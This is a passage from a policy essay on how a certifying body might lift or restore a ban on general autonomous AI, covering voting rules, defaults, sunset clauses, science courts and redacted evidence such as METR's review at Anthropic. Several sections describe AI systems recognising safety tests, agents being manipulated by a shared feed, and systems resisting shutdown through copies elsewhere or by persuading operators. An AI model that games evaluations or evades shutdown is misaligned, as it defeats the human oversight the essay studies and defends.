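| 13–2 | 4.2 million to 1 | 34 to 1 | Only if independent |
| 15–0 | 1.1 billion to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | Only if independent |

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect in police line-ups. They assumed a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time and an innocent one about 13 percent of the time. If one line-up in a hundred is so biased that witnesses choose the suspect 90 percent of the time regardless of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95 percent certain. If one in 10,000 is that biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. The paper also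 cites the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant in a capital case if its judges all voted to convict.

A statistics blog post, *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, describes these conclusions as a bit exaggerated and suggests that they rely heavily on an assumption of independence. The objection has some force, because witnesses who all had a clear view of the culprit would naturally agree, and so would experts who had all checked a sound proof. A certifier that refused every unanimous approval, as the Sanhedrin refused unanimous convictions, would reject the clearest cases along with the suspicious ones.

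But even when experts always recognise a safe system, the limit stays at 20 to 1 however many of them vote. If two panels used separate evidence, each with an independent 5 percent chance of such a flaw, both would be fooled in only 0.25 percent of unsafe cases, and the limit would rise to 400 to 1. Independent evidence can therefore matter more than a larger majority. The second set of tests would have to use different methods as well as different testers, because a system that recognises one laboratory's tests may also recognise another laboratory's copy of them.

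The same caution applies if the certifier uses AI agents to review evidence. In an experiment in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents read a shared feed and more than half accepted a rumour, both when they decided by majority vote and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their work. The paper suggests recording which evidence supports each conclusion and which connections an agent has added, which human panels could also do.

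### Why unanimity can backfire

A unanimity rule can fail to prevent a ban from being lifted too early if voters think strategically, even though one doubtful expert can block the decision. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed that requiring unanimous jury verdicts can lead to many wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and that a larger jury may even convict more innocent people.

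The reason is that a vote matters only when it changes the result. Suppose one of the 15 experts has evidence that suggests danger. Under unanimity, that expert's no vote changes the result only if the other 14 have all voted yes. If those 14 voted honestly, their combined evidence far outweighs the expert's own, and the odds of safety are still about 67 million to 1. A rational expert would then vote yes despite the warning. But the others can reason in the same way, and the more of them do, the less anyone can infer about their evidence from their yes votes.

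In the model, experts whose evidence suggests danger end up randomizing their votes. With the numbers used above and no shared flaw, each votes yes about 48 percent of the time.

| Rule and behaviour | Chance of lifting the ban if the systems are unsafe | Chance of keeping it if they are safe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 15, honest votes | 1.1 in 10,000 | 6 percent |
| Unanimity, honest votes | 3 in 100 billion | 96 percent |
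| Unanimity, strategic votes | 3.2 in 10,000 | 81 percent |

Strategic voting makes unanimity worse than the ten-vote rule on both counts. Under the ten-vote rule, experts have no reason to vote against their own evidence, because an expert's vote changes the outcome only when the other 14 split nine to five.

Few experts would calculate this precisely, but many would hesitate to hold out against 14 respected colleagues. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* replied that real juries can talk before they vote, and that a split jury leads to a mistrial and perhaps a new trial, not an acquittal. Under these conditions, jurors have more reason to be honest, and unanimity can work well. A certifier could copy both features by discussing the evidence before voting and treating a failed vote as a reason to gather more evidence.

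This defence works better for scientists than for governments. Discussion helps when voters share a goal and differ only in what they know. A government that wanted the ban to end for commercial reasons could misreport its evidence in the discussion as well as in the vote.

### Which error each rule favours

Suppose that a council of 15 is considering a motion to lift the ban and that ten members support it.

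| Rule for lifting | Error that it makes more likely | Would 10–5 lift the ban? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Premature lifting | Yes |
| Two-thirds majority | Some needless retention | Yes, with no vote to spare |
| Three-quarters majority | More needless retention | No |
| Consensus | Needless retention | No, if any of the five formally objects |
| Double majority | Needless retention when the two groups disagree | Only with a majority in each group |
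| Veto for particular members | Needless retention if one of them wants the ban to stay | Only if none of the five has a veto |

Consensus is slightly looser than unanimity because a member with doubts can stay silent, but in practice every member still has a veto. The risk of deadlock therefore grows quickly with the number of members. If each member has a 5 percent chance of blocking the motion for reasons unrelated to safety, a council of two, like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft, is blocked about 10 percent of the time, and a council of 15 about 54 percent of the time.

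Double majorities make the result depend on who votes yes. If the council had five leading AI states and ten others, a motion supported by three leading states and seven others would pass. A motion that all ten others supported and all five leading states opposed would fail, although it also had ten votes.

A supermajority rule protects against lifting the ban too early only if members judge the evidence separately. If ten governments follow one powerful ally, their ten votes may carry no more information than the ally's vote alone. The whaling commission required a three-quarters majority, which was hard to reach, but votes could pass or fail for reasons that had little to do with the number of whales.

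### The default as a hidden voting rule

The effect of a voting rule depends on what happens when a motion fails. If a motion needs ten of 15 votes, a two-thirds majority, any six members can block it. That minority can keep the ban in force if the ban continues until members vote to lift it, but can end the ban if it lapses unless members vote to renew it. A veto holder can likewise secure whichever outcome is the default.

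The default also determines which outcome an absence favors. A member who stays away helps keep the ban if lifting it takes ten votes, but helps end it if renewing it takes ten. A chair who never calls a vote also favors the default, so the law should set a date for the vote and specify who can demand one.

The UN Security Council has used both kinds of default. Its resolutions need nine of 15 votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

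### Iraq: sanctions until the Council agreed to end them

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) kept most trade sanctions on Iraq and set conditions for ending them. Paragraph 22 dealt with Iraq's exports, mainly oil. Iraq had to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its missiles with a range over 150 kilometres, and accept monitoring. The Council also had to approve a plan for a compensation fund. The export ban would then have "no further force or effect".

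The provision for ending the ban applied only "upon Council agreement" that Iraq had completed the required actions. One permanent member could therefore have kept the ban in place by refusing to agree, even if Iraq had done everything required.

Paragraph 21 set a vaguer test for goods sold *to* Iraq. The Council had to review that ban every 60 days in light of Iraq's "policies and practices", including its compliance with all relevant resolutions. A review did not have to end in a vote. By 1995 the members disagreed about how to read the two paragraphs, according to MERIP (1995), a publisher of Middle East research.

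The Council ended most of the sanctions only in May 2003, after an American-led invasion had removed Iraq's government. American investigators concluded the next year that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. The default had kept sanctions in place long after Iraq met at least part of the test. But Iraq had destroyed many of the weapons secretly and obstructed inspectors for years, so Council members had good reason to doubt Iraq. A developer that wanted an AI ban to end could create the same problem by fixing a danger without letting anyone verify the work.

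### Iran: sanctions unless the Council voted against them

In 2015 the Council endorsed a nuclear agreement with Iran and lifted earlier sanctions through Resolution 2231. It also reversed the usual effect of the veto. UN News (2025) explains the procedure, known as snapback:

1. A participant in the agreement notifies the Council of "significant non-performance".
2. Within 30 days, the Council votes on a resolution to *continue* the relief from sanctions.
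3. If that resolution fails, the old sanctions return.

JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* reports that the drafters designed the procedure for restoring UN sanctions on Iran so that no permanent member could block it. Russia could not veto the sanctions' return because restoring them required no resolution. The United States, Britain and France could each have vetoed continued relief, even if the other 14 members supported it.

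France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the procedure in August 2025. On 19 September four members voted to continue the relief, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later the Council rejected, by the same margin, a resolution to extend the arrangement, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

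Russia and China disputed the legality of the procedure, and China blamed the crisis on the US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018. Britain replied that a notification from a participant was enough to start the process. No neutral body had to establish a breach first, although the International Atomic Energy Agency had reported that Iran exceeded the agreed limits. A trigger this sensitive reduces the chance that a real danger goes unanswered, but causes more false alarms.

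Snapback restored the sanctions by default, but a veto could still block their monitoring. The panel of experts that would monitor them had a mandate of only one year. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that 11 Security Council members voted in September 2026 to renew the mandate and that Russia and China vetoed the renewal. Nobody had ever approved the panel's proposed members. A Russian veto had ended the monitoring of sanctions on North Korea in the same way in 2024.

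The veto ended the monitoring of the sanctions but could not end the sanctions themselves. An AI treaty could fail in a similar way if its limit on training computation continued indefinitely but its inspectors needed a new mandate every year. The ban, its inspectorate and the inspectorate's budget should therefore either all continue or all expire if no decision is made.

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. Its main advantage is that supporters of a ban must defend it regularly. Officials who would never start a debate about repeal have to show that the danger remains, so a ban that has outlived its purpose is more likely to end.

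The risk of a lapse accumulates with each renewal, though. Suppose a ban needs renewal every five years and each renewal has a 90 percent chance of passing while the danger remains. The chance that five in a row pass is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59 percent. A ban that should last 30 years would therefore have about a 41 percent chance of lapsing early, perhaps because of an election or an unrelated quarrel between two governments.

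Expiry dates also affect negotiations. Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October 2025, and the European governments started snapback about seven weeks before then. The deadline presumably encouraged them to act while they still could. Britain said the Europeans had offered Iran an extension if it resumed cooperation with inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium and returned to serious negotiations. The dispute continued after the expiry date because Russia maintains that the resolution expired on schedule and that the sanctions issue ended with it, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

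If ending a ban on general autonomous AI too early is much worse than keeping it too long, the ban should not lapse merely because nobody could agree. The law can still force a decision by requiring the certifier to vote regularly, for example every two years, and to publish what evidence would change the result. A sunset clause would also create pressure to decide, but it would end the ban if no decision were made.

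A sunset clause suits a relaxation better. If a higher training limit expired after two years unless the certifier renewed it, deadlock would restore the stricter rule. Developers would dislike the uncertainty, and some would invest less, but this is probably acceptable if renewal depends on test results they can see in advance.

### Different thresholds for relaxing and restoring

Restoring an AI ban should take fewer votes than relaxing it, although many constitutions and treaties use the same majority to make a rule and to undo it. If both decisions take 10 of 15 votes, six members can block restoration after evidence of danger appears. The certifier would have had to be 99 percent sure of safety to relax the ban, but would then need strong evidence of danger to restore it.

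The threshold formula supports a much lower bar for restoring the ban. If the costs were unchanged, the ban should return as soon as the probability of safety fell below 99 percent. But the costs change somewhat because people come to depend on the new systems. If this triples *D*, the cost of a needless ban, while *C* stays at 99 times the original *D*, the threshold falls to 99/102, or about 97 percent. The certifier should then relax the ban above 99 percent, restore it below 97 percent and leave the rules unchanged in between. This gap keeps the rules from changing back and forth with every new study.

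At least ten of the panel's 15 independent experts would have to vote that the systems are safe for the ban to be relaxed. If a later vote were 9–6, the probability of safety would be 98.5 percent and the ban would stay relaxed. If it were 8–7, the probability would fall to 80 percent, so the ban should return even though most of the experts still thought the systems safe.

A low threshold for restoring the ban invites abuse by members who never wanted it relaxed. The law could require them to cite new evidence, and could make any restoration temporary until the certifier has examined the evidence. If the certifier then reached no decision, the restoration should stand, as the sanctions did under snapback.

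Reinstating a rule does not undo what happened while it was lifted. The International Atomic Energy Agency has said that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade, and its inspectors have not been able to verify the stockpile since the attacks of June 2025. The reinstated sanctions did not remove it. A reinstated AI ban would also leave existing models in place, so any relaxation should require developers to keep new models where an inspector can find them and shut them down.

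## Science courts and adversarial hearings

When all the experts on a panel have read the same misleading evidence, an opponent whose job is to find the flaw might show them what is wrong with it, which no voting rule will do. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz wanted governments to use such opponents when they rely on disputed science, in a procedure that journalists named the science court.

### Kantrowitz's procedure

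Kantrowitz proposed a science court to Congress in March 1967, according to Field's *Science Courts*. He was concerned with decisions that involve both scientific and political or moral questions, and that governments must make before scientists agree. Governments usually turned to advisory committees for help. Jurs (2010), in *Science Court*, reports that Kantrowitz distrusted these committees because their members often had fixed opinions and did not answer to the public. He wanted to separate the scientific questions from the political ones and the judges from the advocates, and to publish the results. In 1975 he added cross-examination and a standing group of judges to the proposal.

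A White House task force that Kantrowitz chaired worked out the details in 1976:

1. Interested groups apply to argue one side of a dispute, and the organisers choose among them much as an agency chooses a contractor.
2. The advocates list the relevant factual statements. Those that both sides accept need no hearing.
3. The advocates argue over the remaining statements and cross-examine each other.
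4. The judges are scientists from neighbouring fields, who can follow the evidence but are less likely to have taken sides.
5. The judges publish the agreed statements, their findings on the disputed ones, and a list of questions that the evidence cannot answer.

According to *Proposed Science Court*, the judges do not recommend a policy, and each finding stands only until new evidence appears. Mazur (1993), a task force member who had independently thought of a similar procedure, gives an example in *The Science Court*. The judges could decide whether a dose of radiation could cause a certain number of cancers, but not whether society should accept those cancers in return for electricity.

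### The Minnesota power line

About 250 people discussed the plan at a meeting in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976. Its best-known critic, the anthropologist Margaret Mead, ended up supporting a trial run, and by January 1977 the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had done the same. Jimmy Carter became president that month. His administration had other priorities, though it was not hostile to the idea, and the federal trial run never took place.

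Minnesota also considered a science court, after farmers opposed a high-voltage power line across their fields. MinnPost's *In the 1970s some Minnesota farmers were very upset about a plan* (2020) recounts that state regulators held public hearings, rejected claims that the line would damage people's health, and let construction proceed. The state's supreme court upheld the decision. Some opponents blocked surveyors and damaged equipment, and a guard was shot and wounded. The new governor, Rudy Perpich, suggested a science court in early 1977, and a mediator negotiated with both sides for months, but they never agreed to hold one.

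Critics took this as proof that science courts would not work, while supporters replied that the dispute was already too far advanced. Mazur's experience suggests a more general reason. In every trial of the procedure he knew of, the side losing the political fight wanted a hearing, and the winning side had to be pushed into it. Minnesota seems to fit the pattern, because the utilities already had permission to build, and the Minnesota Historical Society's *Power Line Controversy* describes a December 1977 issue of the protesters' newsletter that included articles calling for a science court.

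If a ban on general autonomous AI continued by default, developers would want a hearing and supporters of the ban would have little to gain from one. Without an opponent, no one would cross-examine the developers' advocates. The law should therefore fund an opposing team and give it access to the developers' evidence, in closed session if necessary.

Jurs reports that Kantrowitz blamed the failure of his plan on politicians and scientists in Washington who did not want "an institution that might not be easy to control". Mazur adds that protest groups later became professional lobbies. Technical disputes then looked more orderly, but he doubts that governments resolved them any better.

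### Objections and replies

Barry Casper, a physicist at Carleton College in Minnesota, argued that facts and values do not separate cleanly, because choosing which factual questions to ask is a value judgement. Casper was not neutral about the power line. He ran in the 1978 Democratic primary with one of the protesting farmers and won 20 percent of the vote against Perpich, according to *Farmers Topple Towers* (Tripp, 1980). But he had published the objection in 1976, before the Minnesota attempt began.

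In *The Separation of Facts and Values*, Kantrowitz (1995) urged scientists to settle their conflicts as neutrally as possible, which does not require separating facts from values perfectly. Mazur says separating the two was easy in practice. Participants in a hearing could examine whether chemicals leaking at Love Canal, a polluted neighbourhood in New York State, had made residents ill, without considering what anyone should do for them.

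This reply does not fully answer Casper. The judges at a hearing could establish that an AI system accepts shutdown but not consider whether it would put millions of people out of work, and the public might still hear that experts had found it safe. Each side should therefore be able to add questions to the list, and the published result should include the questions that the judges did not consider.

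Other critics thought that adversarial procedure rewards winning more than accuracy. Kantrowitz answered that scientists on advisory committees already argue for policies they prefer, only less openly. When advocates declare their positions, everyone knows which side they are on, and each side has a reason to expose the other's weak points. That is a good reason to prefer a science court to a committee, but it does not help if one side can afford much better advocates. Equal funding would help, as would written exchanges, in which quick speaking counts for less.

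The choice of judges is harder to defend. Richard Talbott, another critic, pointed out that anyone competent to understand a dispute has probably formed an opinion about it. Kantrowitz proposed using scientists from neighbouring fields, who would know less about the subject but be less likely to have taken a side. For AI, statisticians and computer security specialists could judge much of the evidence about shutdown, but they might miss a flaw that only someone who has trained such systems would recognise. The opposing team could include people with that experience, since its members do not have to be neutral.

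### Smaller trials

Mazur tried the first steps of the procedure in a similar dispute over power lines in New York. The leading scientists on the two sides had testified at the same hearings but had never discussed their disagreements directly. He asked the two scientists who warned of a health hazard to list their factual claims, then sent the list to their opponents, who called it vague and untestable. The two rewrote it, and their opponents generally found the new version much better. Some disagreements disappeared once the wording was less extreme.

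Kantrowitz ran hearings at universities on Love Canal and on missile defence. The questions still in dispute at the end were always ones that nobody could answer yet, usually for lack of data. Mazur therefore concluded that a science court could do without judges. A referee could help the two sides write down what they agreed and disagreed on. That may be enough for a university seminar, but a developer with billions of dollars at stake might refuse to concede a point that the evidence had settled, and it would then be useful to have judges who could rule on it.

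The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) came closer to a real science court when it reviewed the sweetener aspartame. *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* (Jasanoff, 1993) describes how three scientists heard evidence from others who disagreed about its safety. The three wanted more tests to find out whether aspartame caused brain tumours, but the FDA overruled them and approved some uses without waiting for those tests.

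Jasanoff prefers negotiation and compares the aspartame case with the FDA's review of sulfites, preservatives that can cause severe allergic reactions. An expert panel first proposed warning labels. After a public meeting with consumer groups, the food industry and scientists, it recommended banning sulfites in some foods, such as fresh produce on salad bars. The FDA agreed, and nobody seriously objected. But the lack of objections shows only that people accepted the decision, not that it was correct. The panel also combined the scientific finding with the choice of how much protection people should have. If experts negotiated a compromise on ending an AI ban, it could hide how much danger they thought remained.

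### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has run the nearest thing to such a hearing on AI risk. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither specialists nor skilled general forecasters persuaded the other group much during four months of discussion in the institute's first tournament. Some readers suspected that the participants had not engaged with each other's arguments enough.

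The institute therefore ran a smaller and more intensive project in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes it. The project brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were "superforecasters" with excellent records on short-range predictions. They debated online and in video calls, where each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

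Working without judges, the participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change their forecasts of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. One of the best questions was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

| Median forecast | Worried group | Sceptics |
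|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Evaluators find the dangerous abilities by 2030 | 25% | 1% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 if they do | 25% | 1% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 if they do not | 23% | 0.10% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

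The debate caused only part of the small change in the forecasts. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI.

Answering the METR question would close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical pair of participants. A finding that AI had the dangerous abilities would raise the sceptics' forecast tenfold, but only to 1 percent. Whether governments required tests before a model's release made no difference to the median forecast in either group, so meeting an exit criterion of that kind probably wouldn't persuade either side that the danger had changed.

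The two groups disagreed more about the long term. Both expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They differed on how soon it would go far beyond that, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group thought of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

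Misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether people they respected changed their minds. If the experts on a certifying panel rely on each other in the same way, their votes will be less independent than they look.

The project was small, its organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, and AI has advanced greatly since 2023. Even so, its outcome is a reason to doubt that debate will produce "broad scientific consensus" if drafters make that an exit criterion. It is weaker evidence against hearings on narrow questions, because a claim about one existing system is much easier to test than a forecast for 2100.

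### Will this system accept shutdown?

People can interpret even a narrow question differently. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that when asked whether an AI will resist shutdown, a worried person may imagine it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may imagine a harmless incident that technically counts as resistance.

Suppose a developer claims its system will accept shutdown. The advocates would first have to agree on a precise version of the claim, such as "When an authorised operator sends the stop command, this version of the system ends all its activity within ten seconds, and it does nothing to prevent, delay or reverse the stop." The opposing team would ask whether "all its activity" includes copies on other machines and tasks the system has passed to other AI agents. The advocates could then debate each part of the claim separately.

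| Part of the claim | What a hearing could settle |
|---|---|
| The system stopped in all of 30,000 tests | All of it, from the logs and a repeat of some tests |
| It fails less than once in 10,000 times under similar conditions | Most of it, if both sides accept the tests as a fair sample |
| It did not behave well merely because it recognised the tests | Some of it, because the opposing team could prove recognition but the developer could hardly rule it out |
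| It would still stop if it had more power or a stronger reason to continue | Very little, unless somebody could test this safely |
| Operators would notice a problem and send the command in time | Some of it, from drills |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Nothing, because this is a value judgement |

The figure of one in 10,000 comes from the same 3/*n* rule as the estimate for recombinant DNA experiments. If operators sent a million stop commands a year, a failure rate just below that limit would still mean nearly 100 failures. Most might be harmless software faults, but the average rate would count them the same as a refusal by a system that was trying to escape, and a single such refusal could be a disaster.

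The opposing team also has an easier task than the developer, because one refusal would disprove the developer's claim, while no number of successful tests can fully prove it. Mazur (1981) argues in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values* that showing an effect does not exist is, in general, intrinsically difficult. The judges would therefore often have to report that no finding is possible. If the burden of proof lies with those who want to end the ban, such a report should count against lifting it.

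The judges could also state how uncertain they are. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die that has a star on one side and may have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6. Judges could likewise publish one figure for what the evidence supports and a higher one for what it does not rule out. A wide gap between the two would show the certifier that more tests are needed, whereas a single figure in the middle would hide this.

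### When a computer has checked the proof

A formal proof needs much less cross-examination than a test result. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Lean's community certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks. People can therefore accept the result without reading all those lines or trusting the company.

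But somebody has to check that the statement proved is really the Riemann hypothesis. That is fairly easy, because the hypothesis takes only a few lines to write and mathematicians agree on what it means. There is no agreed mathematical statement of "this AI system is safe".

A developer might prove, for example, that its program sends no commands to other machines after it receives the stop signal. Even a flawless proof might not cover copies already running elsewhere, or a message that persuaded the operator not to send the signal. It would also depend on the chips working as designed.

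A hearing on such a proof should examine the theorem's statement and assumptions, and leave checking the individual steps to the computer. The opposing team would look for a disaster that could happen even if the theorem were true. Finding a realistic one would show that the theorem is not enough to establish safety. If the team found none, the certifier would still have to judge how thorough the search had been. Drafters who want to use a particular theorem as an exit criterion should hold this hearing before the ban begins, because the computer will later accept any valid proof of that theorem, even if they chose the wrong one.

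## Deciding on secret or hazardous evidence

Anyone with a computer can check a Lean proof, because nothing in it is secret. Most other evidence about an AI system comes from inside the company that built it, and the company or a government may refuse to publish it. A certifier may then have to decide partly on evidence that the public cannot examine.

### Why the strongest evidence stays private

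The most convincing evidence that a system is safe would probably describe how its developer trained and monitored it, and which attacks nearly got past its safeguards. A competitor could copy the training methods, and a criminal could build on those attacks. If the safety tests became public, they could end up in the training data of later systems, which might then recognise the tests. Governments also have secrets, such as how they found out about another country's hidden project.

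Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two of these reasons for not publishing everything relevant to its safety work. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computation and training, is commercially sensitive.

A certifier should treat trade secrets and hazardous evidence differently. A trade secret protects its owner's income, and a government that publishes one can pay compensation. But nobody can recall published instructions for building a dangerous system. Some evidence is both secret and hazardous. A faster training method, for example, is valuable to its owner and would also help a project secretly violating the ban. Developers have an incentive to present commercial secrets as hazards, so someone other than the developer should check whether the evidence is hazardous.

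### METR's redacted assessment

In November 2026 the non-profit evaluator METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computation, headcount and AI use. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the data included scores for unreleased models, but METR neither requested nor received access to the models. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline requests for data and remove any non-public information from the published text.

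Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, and it confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The main evidence left in the public version is a score that combines many benchmarks. It rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. A reader with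 only these figures could hardly tell whether the pace had increased slightly or nearly tripled. METR's team had also seen intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, and told readers that they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Because of this ambiguity, readers have to trust METR's interpretation as well as its honesty, and an equally competent team might have interpreted the evidence differently.

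Partway through the study, before METR had reached a conclusion on the question, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Readers can see when a passage has been blacked out, but they would not have known about the dropped check if METR had not reported it.

Private access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's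 mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the British House of Commons, requested the unredacted report in November. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December, because the material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify. In a letter with the same title, Byrne (2026) replied that day, asking for a copy by 11 December and arguing that a reason for not publishing the material did not rule out showing it to the committee in confidence. Byrne is right, though each additional copy makes a leak more likely. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI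 in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report but suggests that Congress subpoena the full version.

### What outsiders lose

Secrecy makes it less likely that anyone will find a mistake before the decision. Suppose a safety argument contains a flaw that each competent reader has a 2 percent chance of noticing. If they all read independently, three reviewers would find the flaw about 6 percent of the time, and 200 readers about 98 percent. Real readers are less independent, so publication would help less, but still a lot.

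Secrecy also makes it harder to develop standards for judging the evidence. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make safety claims in a form that auditors can cleanly verify. No one has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, either. A financial auditor can examine a company's books in private because accounting standards are public and well established. Researchers still have to work out equivalent standards for AI, which is difficult when most of them cannot see the evidence.

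Anthropic's response is to give evaluators "employee-like access", so that they understand its systems nearly as well as it does, but everyone else still has to trust the evaluators' conclusions. The access is also voluntary. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September the company declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute. A certifier would have more leverage, because it could refuse to end the ban until it had seen the evidence it needed.

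### The bird flu papers of 2011–2012

A US advisory board faced a similar choice over two papers on H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads in people. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) thought the public should know the general result, because until then nobody had been sure that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. But the details might have helped somebody make such a virus, so in December 2011 the board recommended publishing the papers without them.

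The authors presented unpublished data at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 and then revised their papers. The board reconsidered them on 29 and 30 March in a closed session that included a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that the board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some further scientific clarification.

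Several things had changed the majority's mind:

- **The danger looked smaller.** Fouchier's revised paper made clear that the airborne viruses had not killed the ferrets, according to CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*. The majority concluded that the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and airborne.
- **The benefits looked larger.** New field data suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. Kawaoka told Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that he thought a better understanding of these benefits had influenced the board.
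- **Withholding the details had its own cost.** Members worried that other countries would see the United States as hiding useful health information and would cooperate less against future outbreaks.

The six dissenters had seen the same evidence. They thought Fouchier's altered viruses appeared as harmful as the original strain, and that the paper would immediately help anyone who wanted to misuse it. They also doubted that surveillance was good enough to benefit much from the data soon. The board published both sides' reasons, so outsiders could see that the split was partly over a factual question about the virus, which they could not have learned from the vote count alone.

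The board also wanted a secure way to give sensitive details to people who needed them, such as health officials, but none existed, so in practice it had to choose between showing the details to everyone and showing them to almost nobody. An AI certifier should set up controlled access before it has sensitive evidence to share.

Starting with redaction was sensible given what the board knew in December, because the board could reverse a redaction but not a publication. Both papers appeared within three months of the March meeting.

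### Ways of using evidence that nobody can publish

The simplest procedure is to let a few trusted reviewers read everything, but they need to judge the redactions as well as the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concerned an Anthropic report that relied substantially on non-public evidence, but METR did not review whether Anthropic had been right to leave that evidence out. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A certifier's reviewers should always receive both and report whether the public version is misleading.

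Reviewers who hold valuable secrets also become targets. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for using public AI models, and that in May attackers systematically probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

A closed hearing with a published summary, like the biosecurity board's March meeting, lets members question the researchers directly. Its fairness depends on who chooses the speakers and who writes the summary. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, later complained that the meeting's organisers had chosen speakers in a way that favoured publication. People outside the room could not judge whether he was right. Hearings would be fairer if each side named some of the speakers and dissenters wrote their own part of the summary.

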